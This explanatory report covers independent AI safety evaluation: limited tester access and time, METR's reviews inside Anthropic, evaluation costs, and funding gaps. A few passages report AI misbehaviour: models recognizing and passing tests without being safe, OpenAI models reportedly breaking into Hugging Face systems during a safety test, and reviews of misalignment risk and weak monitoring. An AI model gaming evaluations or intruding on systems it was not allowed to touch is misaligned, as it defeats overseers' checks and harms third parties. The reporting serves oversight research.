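In September 2025 the same researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become "touchy" and they didn't want to look bad. A third said that sensitive content gets attention because offensive output can damage a company's reputation.

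Other interviewees blamed practical difficulties. One nonprofit developer lacked the research staff to evaluate social impact. Someone at a company said that most of these topics have no good tests and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. Developers that rent computing power may not know the data center's location, which they need to estimate its emissions.

An employee's admission that the company plays down bias because of the political climate is more credible than a complaint about missing staff or methods, because the admission reflects badly on the employer. The complaint may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse. Environmental reporting gives a reason to doubt that excuse, since developers had already shown they could do such reporting before it collapsed.

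Ten interviews can suggest reasons but can't show how common each one is. The researchers also got far fewer responses from outside Europe and North America. They kept the interviewees anonymous, which probably made them more candid but also means readers can't check their claims.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once.

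Suppose a team can finish 100 test runs a day. It can do 2,100 in three weeks but only 300 in three days. If the model does something dangerous once in every 500 runs on average, the longer test has a 98.5% chance of catching it and the shorter one has a 45% chance. If two teams split those 300 runs evenly, each team's chance falls to 26%.

Short deadlines limit the evaluation of open-ended work even more than other testing. A program can score thousands of answers overnight, but GDPval's experts needed nearly two hours for the first comparison on a task. A tester with three days therefore has a strong reason to choose tests that a program can score.

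Axios does not say how many testers had lost time, and testers have an interest in asking for more. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the deeper problem is that companies give access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He sees the short deadlines and limited access as consequences of this.

METR's record shows how much evaluators depend on developers' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three are about DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can also test closed models through the public interface after release, with the limits described earlier, but by then customers are already using them.

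Companies may also control what testers publish. In a November 2025 review of pre-release testing, the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists at least nine outside groups that tested one developer's models. These groups could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

### Testing without settled methods

More time would not solve every problem, because the methods are also weak. In September 2026, Huo reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

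Writing from inside the field, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardized safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, even though people talk about outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" them. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of its intentions may only have learned to pass that kind of test.

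Similar concerns come from people at the companies, not just from outside testers, who could gain work from more evaluation. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and universities, argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that current evaluation is insufficient. They say common benchmarks may not measure what matters, and testing each case separately is hard to do at scale.

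Some evaluators want to test models earlier and see more of how they work. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators also need to examine models' internal workings because models can recognize tests. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, adds that a dangerous model could do harm before release, during training or testing. Axios gives a recent example in which OpenAI's models, during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

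### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR increasingly deep access, so their work together is a useful test of how much access helps. For a review published in May 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, along with an internal review and the questions from a staff survey about using models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. It thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were poorly designed. METR would have found it much harder to judge the questions without seeing them.

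In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

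Anthropic could have redacted this review or stopped its publication, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will allow some public criticism, but weaker evidence about reviews in general, because readers may never learn of a review that a company vetoes.

METR's next project went much further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

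*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes data on several stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Outsiders can't get any of this through an API. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

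METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

The deeper access showed that what Anthropic had told the public differed from what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but "about two" would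 have been more informative.

The project also shows why evaluators need more than interviews. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company's models don't necessarily improve 12 times faster as a result, since a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a long training run. An evaluator who had only the staff's impressions could easily have concluded that progress had sped up far more than it had.

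METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Seeing the evidence and being able to show it

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The title's distinction between access and evidence fits METR's November assessment. METR saw a great deal of evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's judgment of that evidence but not the evidence itself.

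The redactions covered key measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since a competitor would value a detailed account of what speeds up AI research. But outsiders can't tell whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

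METR got the right to say where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, so readers can at least see which conclusions depend on trust.

The unredacted evidence supports a weaker version of METR's conclusion. On Anthropic's combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower. The redacted evidence may therefore have done more to convince METR that the speedup was real than to establish its size.

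Even this much access did not show how well models do open-ended work. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it carries over to broader abilities. The best models also score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. The result would have been a rare independent figure for how much a leading company invests in safety compared with capabilities.

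Evaluators have interests too. Anthropic had offered a job to one member of METR's team, who turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Disclosing both facts lets readers take them into account but does not remove the pressure.

Reliance on a single group would fall if a second team received the same confidential data and reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two disagreed, the public would learn, without Anthropic having to publish the evidence, that it was open to interpretation. Mowshowitz favors having Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outsiders have better ways to check companies' financial statements and food supply chains than AI developers' safety claims.

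### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Outside evaluations can also have no effect because nobody acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public signs that companies had responded to such evaluations. It collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation groups, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

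The researchers classified 211 of the findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, judged by the companies' own published safety policies. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company said publicly that it was responding to that finding.

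The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that had no known public response. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who found the fault. It may also have good reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed description of a fix can help people look for ways around it. If the researchers found every public response, companies ignored at most 86% of the findings, and the true share could be much lower.

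Outsiders could look for unannounced fixes by repeating the original tests. If a method that once got a model to give dangerous instructions no longer works, the company has probably changed something, though it may have done so for another reason. Outsiders can repeat a test only while the model is still available, and some of the findings date from 2023.

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal rules for access, company responses and follow-up checks. Requiring companies to answer each serious finding would also give researchers better data, because they could tell whether a company had quietly fixed a fault or decided not to fix it. They can't tell this from the public record now.

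## What it costs to run an evaluation

An outsider who repeats a test to see whether a company has fixed a fault has to pay to run it. Companies charge by the token for use of their models, so the bill covers everything the tested model reads and writes, and often the tokens used by a model that grades its answers. Several groups have published what their evaluations cost since 2022. Tokens have become much cheaper since then, but evaluating the best models has not become much cheaper.

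### From short questions to long tasks

HELM, a Stanford benchmark, tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, such as answering questions and summarizing news. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists the cost of testing each one. Commercial models ranged from $85, for a coding model that took only a fraction of the tests, to $10,926. Each model the researchers ran themselves took between 540 and 4,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. These add up to about $43,000 and 19,500 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total at roughly $100,000, which implies a price of about $2.90 per GPU-hour. The researchers did not have to pay all of this, because companies donated the use of their commercial models.

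Ranking the models would have taken far less computing. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew random samples of HELM's questions and checked how much the ranking changed. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking. They then designed a procedure that asks a new model a few questions first and asks more only if it looks like one of the best. This cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and barely changed the ranking.

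Such a large saving was possible because HELM's models were so unequal. The largest had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Under Miller's formula, a gap ten times as wide takes a hundredth as many questions to detect. But models next to each other in HELM's ranking often swapped places even with every question included, and Perlitz and colleagues concluded that the benchmark could not reliably identify the best model. They also found that dropping whole subjects changed the ranking much more than dropping questions within each subject.

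Agents are much more expensive to test, because each task can take dozens of steps and each step needs at least one call to the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. In HELM, a question to the largest version of GPT-3 had cost about 1.4 cents.

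Spending more did not reliably give better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test succeeded on 40% of tasks, while one that cost $171 succeeded on 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also had to throw away the results of one expensive set of runs after finding leaked test data in the agent's software.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) looked for savings like HELM's. Its method keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since a task that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail does little to distinguish between them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making testing 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times.

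The saving is small partly because agent benchmarks have few tasks. Cutting HELM's core tests by 99% would still leave 650 of their 65,000 questions, but the same cut is impossible for a benchmark with 50 tasks. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory, so tasks that distinguished last year's agents may not distinguish this year's. Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best methods of choosing tasks ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but they predicted the agents' scores much less accurately. Ndzomga used only benchmarks with pass-or-fail or nearly pass-or-fail results, so the saving may not apply to evaluating reports and essays.

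### When grading costs more than the answers

Grading open-ended answers can cost more than producing them. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of 35 medical benchmarks, uses a jury of language models for some of its grading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced all its answers for about $43, and the jury cost $772. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more expensive model, the answers and the jury cost $768 each.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder evaluation. Agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, writing all the code themselves. Each paper has a rubric listing everything a full reproduction needs, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. The table breaks down the cost of testing an agent that runs on OpenAI's o1, using Hugging Face's prices.

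| Expense | One paper | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $400 | $8,000 |
| Renting a GPU for 12 hours | $18 | $360 |
| Grading with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model | $66 | $1,320 |
| **Total** | $484 | $9,680 |

Hugging Face gives a rounded total of $9,500. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the whole benchmark, which is twice as much as running the agent.

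The judge's price matters so much because the judge checks each criterion separately. Each time, it gets the paper, the full rubric and up to ten of the agent's files. A rubric has 416 criteria on average, so the judge processes the same paper hundreds of times, which multiplies any difference in price per token. Checking one criterion costs about 16 cents with o3-mini and $2 with o1.

The extra money buys little accuracy. Starace and colleagues compared several judges' grades with those of human experts, using the same kind of F1 score as the HealthBench check. Random guessing scored 0.49, the o1 judge 0.84 and o3-mini 0.83. GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini but scored only 0.73. Evaluators can therefore save a lot of money by testing several judges on a small set of human-graded work before choosing one. Prices differ widely even within one company's range. In *PlaylistEval* (2026),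 a test of judges for very long videos, three Gemini models cost $9, $21 and $82 to grade the same 630 pairs.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of running the agent and cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. But an agent can write code that looks right and doesn't produce the paper's results. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

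### Why one run is not enough

Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task. Running each task eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of PaperBench from $9,500 to $76,000 per agent.

A single run gives an agent's average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent can do the same task every time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which the success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of them. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only sometimes, and an airline couldn't learn from one run which customer requests the agent would handle reliably.

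Hugging Face cites research by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who found that recent gains in models' capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Errors in the test environment also occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, so one failed attempt is weak evidence about the agent.

Not every evaluation needs eight full runs. An evaluator who only wants a more precise ranking usually does better to add new tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. To estimate consistency, the evaluator could run a random tenth of the tasks seven more times. This would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $68,000, but the estimate would be rougher than one from eight full runs.

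### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined old price lists with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that each year the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

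Both can be true because better models often get their higher scores by writing much more before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new record score takes a hundred times as many, reaching it costs ten times more. By these estimates, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 to $200 next year, but evaluating next year's best model could cost $3,000 to $18,000. The falling price of old models is little help to an evaluator who has to test new ones before the public relies on them.

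The estimate of how much evaluation costs rose for the best models is rough, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Across all models, the average cost rose on a set of difficult science questions and stayed about level on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from METR's maintainers' study.

More recent costs also vary. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of testing each of three models once in June 2026, using the same agent software for all three.

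| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (coding with images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

The cost of SWE-bench Verified works out at $1.43 to $1.87 per task. The benchmark has probably not become more expensive, since the median in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's records was $3.26, although those runs used different software and a smaller set of 50 tasks. GAIA's median was 85 cents per task. In June 2026, GAIA cost 74 cents per task with GPT-5.5 and $7.91 with Claude 5.

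Evaluators also pay more because they move to harder benchmarks once the old ones are saturated. In EarthVerse, released in August 2026, agents get a folder of about 34 files on a real disaster and have to work out what happened. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing one leading model on all 405 tasks costs more than $2,500. The best system got 84.65% of the individual findings right on average, but no system got nearly everything right on more than 34.81% of the tasks.

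### Scores depend on the computing allowed

Evaluators can reduce costs by limiting how many tokens an agent may use on each task, but this changes the result. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They gave agents five attempts at each task, with a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. They plotted how the score rose as the agent used more tokens, rather than reporting a single score.

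According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about two hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging how dangerous a model could be.

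Low token limits also make progress look slower than it is. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that many older models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, while recent ones benefited from limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. For models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster with the high limit than with the low one. An evaluator who keeps the same limit every year to make scores comparable will increasingly underestimate the newest models.

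Large token budgets can add a lot to the cost of an evaluation. AISI's cybersecurity suite has 71 tasks. If a model made five attempts at each task and used all 50 million tokens every time, testing it would take 17.75 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard used. The actual total is lower because attempts end when they succeed, but the hardest tasks use the most tokens, and an agent that fails them may use its whole budget.

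Extra computing did not help on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI explains that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. An evaluator of medical advice may therefore lose little by keeping the token limit low, and could spend the savings on better graders.

Some of the gains also depended on help that users may not have. In one version of the experiment, agents learned whether each answer was correct and could try again up to 999 times. McFadyen and colleagues also ran a version without this feedback, and repeated attempts still raised scores. The feedback is realistic for cybersecurity, because a hacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but less realistic for a research question that nobody has answered.

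### Paying for people and secrets

Expert graders can cost much more than tokens. If three experts each spent GDPval's average of 109 minutes on each of its 220 tasks, they would work about 1,200 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $120,000, three times what the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost. Experts can grade several models' work in one sitting, which lowers the cost per model, but they have to grade again when a new model comes out.

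Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper. At the same assumed wage, 20 hours of grading would cost $2,000, compared with $66 for the o3-mini judge. But the judge relied on a rubric for each paper, which took people several weeks to write and check with help from one of the paper's authors.

Evaluators also need people to attempt the tasks, so that readers can judge a model's score against a human one. On three of PaperBench's papers, people with machine learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. If all nine attempts lasted the full 48 hours, the comparison took 432 hours of skilled work. Evaluators can reuse a human baseline for every later model, though they have to grade each model's output separately. But harder tasks take people longer, and fewer people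 are able to attempt them.

Some tests also require buying unpublished information. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly meant buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

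Such a test could also become outdated quickly, because a secret flaw loses its value once somebody publishes it. One AI company dismissed the expense and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but evaluators would have no prepared set of flaws for comparing models, and the model might break into a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

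### Who can afford it

For a company that builds leading models, the computing bills for evaluation are tiny compared with the cost of training, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million per model. A PaperBench run costs less than 0.02% of the lower figure, and 50 runs during development would cost $475,000, or under 1%. A leading developer that publishes results from a single run could therefore afford more. Expert graders are a more plausible limit, because a company can't always find enough of them quickly.

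Evaluation can take a much larger share of the budget when models are small. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each of 16 small models during training, so that others could study how they learned. Perlitz and colleagues note that running a benchmark on all 2,464 versions can cost more than the training did.

Outsiders have the most difficulty paying for evaluations. Testing six agents on PaperBench three times each, a reasonable design for a research paper, would cost about $171,000. Hugging Face says university groups, journalists and even government safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical options. Gundlach and colleagues add that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over some of this work, but publish only part of their data. A group with little money can still test a model, but it will be tempted to use one run, a low token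 limit and tasks that a program can grade. Those choices would make its results least informative about long, open-ended work.

### Sharing results and stopping early

Part of the expense comes from repeated work. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a final score. Hugging Face wants evaluators to publish their full records in a common format, and it hosts a collection of these records. With saved PaperBench submissions, for example, another group could test a new judge by paying only for grading, which costs $1,320 with o3-mini, instead of about $9,500 for the full evaluation.

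Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. This claim seems too strong for agent benchmarks, where dropping uninformative tasks saves about half the cost. But sharing results loses no accuracy, and it works even for benchmarks that are hard to shrink. The main risk is that published tasks and answers end up in the training data of later models.

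Evaluators can also use shared records to stop a run early. Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 recorded runs to train two small programs, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure. Both use signs such as an agent repeatedly making the same edit while the error message stays the same. When either program's confidence is high enough, the evaluator stops the agent and records the prediction as the result.

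On three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, it changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average and left the ranking almost the same. That is accurate enough for a developer checking whether a change to an agent helped a lot, but it may not be accurate enough to compare leading models, which are often only a point or two apart.

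Early stopping might add to the saving from using fewer tasks. If a benchmark lost 58% of its tasks, the median in Ndzomga's results, and each remaining run were 26% shorter, the cost would fall to about 31% of the original. The true saving may be smaller, because the tasks kept are those of middling difficulty, whose outcomes are probably the hardest to predict. Shi and colleagues' programs learn from runs that clearly passed or failed. To predict the value of a research report, which may depend on a conclusion the agent hasn't written yet, an evaluator would first need many finished reports that experts had judged.

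## Budgets for evaluation compared with budgets for building models

Huyen's last reason for expecting trouble is that evaluation gets much less investment than capabilities. This is easy to believe when a bill of several thousand dollars can stop a university group from testing an agent, while the company that built the agent would hardly notice it. But the evidence people usually give for the claim is about papers and software, not money.

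### Counting papers and tools

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues at DeepMind, made the same complaint before ChatGPT existed. It said that researchers had given little systematic attention to developing evaluations compared with developing algorithms, and that they nearly always used experimental results to improve their algorithms but rarely to improve their tests. The paper's main contribution was a way to average results so that adding copies of a task doesn't change the ranking. The rating method that Liu and colleagues tried on ArenaHard had the same aim. The paper did not measure effort or spending, so its remarks about neglect of evaluation are informed opinion.

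Huyen cites the remark in *AI Engineering* and adds a count of the evaluation tools among about 1,000 of the most popular AI repositories (shared software projects) on GitHub, ranked by users' stars. As of May 2024, there were more than 50, or about 5%, far fewer than the tools for training models and for connecting them to data and other software.

The book also describes roughly exponential growth in the number of evaluation repositories. Huyen cites a 2023 survey by Yupeng Chang and colleagues, in which papers on evaluating language models rose from two a month to almost 35 within half a year.

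Counts like these show what open-source developers and academics were working on. They are poor evidence of how much was invested, because a weekend project and a library that runs hundreds of benchmarks each count as one repository. A low count could be a good sign if most evaluators share a few well-made tools. Huyen's count also misses private tests and the most expensive part of grading open-ended work, which is people's time. GDPval's experts, for example, spent well over a thousand hours comparing deliverables.

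Paper counts, by contrast, can make evaluation look healthier than it is. Most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed never check whether differences between models could be due to chance, but such articles are still included in the count.

### Putting the amounts side by side

Budgets are better evidence, and more of them became known in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarizes what Reuters found about Anthropic's 2025 spending in a draft of the company's filing. The figure for the first half of 2026 comes from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI).

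OpenAI's spending total for 2025 comes from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) saw and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the documents. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives OpenAI's research spending for early 2026.

Outside evaluators publish less about their funding. The UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget, and Congress capped funding for the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR announced a grant through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding program, and Apollo Research got a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work.

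AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit started by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It promotes audits but, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, doesn't perform them. The Decoder reports how much AVERI has raised.

| Organization | Amount | Period | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million ($87 million) | one year, as of 2025 | whole budget |
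| US AI Safety Institute | up to $10 million | fiscal year 2024 | congressional funding |
| METR | about $17 million | announced in 2024 | grant |
| Apollo Research | about $1.5 million | 2023 | start-up grant |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | by January 2026 | total raised |
| Anthropic's program for outside evaluations | no sum announced | 2024 | contracts and purchases |
| Anthropic's wellbeing program | $5 million | 2026 | grants to outside researchers |
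| **Developers** | | | |
| Anthropic | $7.33 billion | 2025 | compute and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | $8.95 billion | January to June 2026 | compute and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | nearly $10 billion | July to September 2026 | compute and infrastructure |
| OpenAI | $34 billion | 2025 | all spending |
| OpenAI | $8.6 billion | January to March 2026 | research and development |

Ratios between most pairs of rows would be misleading. The UK institute's budget is the best one for comparison because it is the only large sum on the evaluation side that covers a known period. However, some of it pays for other research, and the institute may use government computers that the budget doesn't cover.

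Developers' compute bills cover serving customers as well as building models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's first-half compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. That puts research and development at $4.5 billion or more for the six months. If the UK institute's budget has stayed about the same, it had roughly $43 million for that period, so Anthropic spent at least 100 times as much on compute for research and development.

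The same calculation for OpenAI's first quarter, when the institute would have had about $22 million, gives a ratio of about 400. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it covers all research and development, not just computing. The institute also has to divide its attention among all the leading developers, so it can spend even less on any one company's models.

### Grants and funding rounds

Anthropic is offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise roughly $59 billion, nearly 8,000 times what AVERI has raised.

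But this ratio compares money raised rather than money spent. A company can leave money in the bank for years, and a nonprofit may spread a grant over several years. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand. Without knowing how quickly each organization will spend its money, the ratio is a poor measure of their relative effort.

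Spending commitments cause the same confusion on a larger scale. Anthropic has signed compute and infrastructure deals worth about $895.4 billion, but it will spend the money over the next two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about $45 billion a year, not far above Anthropic's annual spending rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's figure of $856 billion is only a plan from an investor presentation. Five months earlier, the company had given investors a figure of $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

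Anthropic's $5 million wellbeing program cost about as much as the company spent on compute and infrastructure every 66 minutes in the third quarter. But the program is one small part of what Anthropic spends on evaluation, so the comparison understates the company's total evaluation effort by an unknown and probably very large factor.

### Whether the gap is growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's figures. That spending grew about fourfold a year, to $7.33 billion in 2025. An evaluator's budget would have had to quadruple every year to stay the same size relative to Anthropic's.

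The UK institute's budget has not grown similarly. The government started it with £100 million in 2023, and two years later its annual budget was about two thirds of that. If the budget has stayed at that level, Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending would have risen from 84 times the institute's budget in 2025 to about 460 times in the third quarter of 2026. The institute's money also buys less testing each year if the price of testing the best model rises as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

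Some of the increase at Anthropic comes from higher prices, however. In the third quarter, the company spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Total expenses are an even worse guide to research effort. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts them at $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

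### What the accounts leave out

Developers do a great deal of evaluation themselves, although all of these comparisons treat evaluation and developers as separate. They need to, because a company that can't tell whether this week's version is better than last week's will waste far more on training than it saves on testing.

The published accounts have no separate line for evaluation, so they don't show how much it costs. The same research budget covers a training run, the tests used to decide whether to keep its result, and the salaries of the people who design those tests. METR's abandoned check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities might have helped a little, but safety research and evaluation only partly overlap.

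A large amount of evaluation also happens inside training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. For code, the grader can be a set of unit tests. For a medical answer or a business plan, it may be another language model applying a rubric, which someone had to write and check against experts' judgments. Developers also build test environments, such as imitation websites or office systems, where agents can practice.

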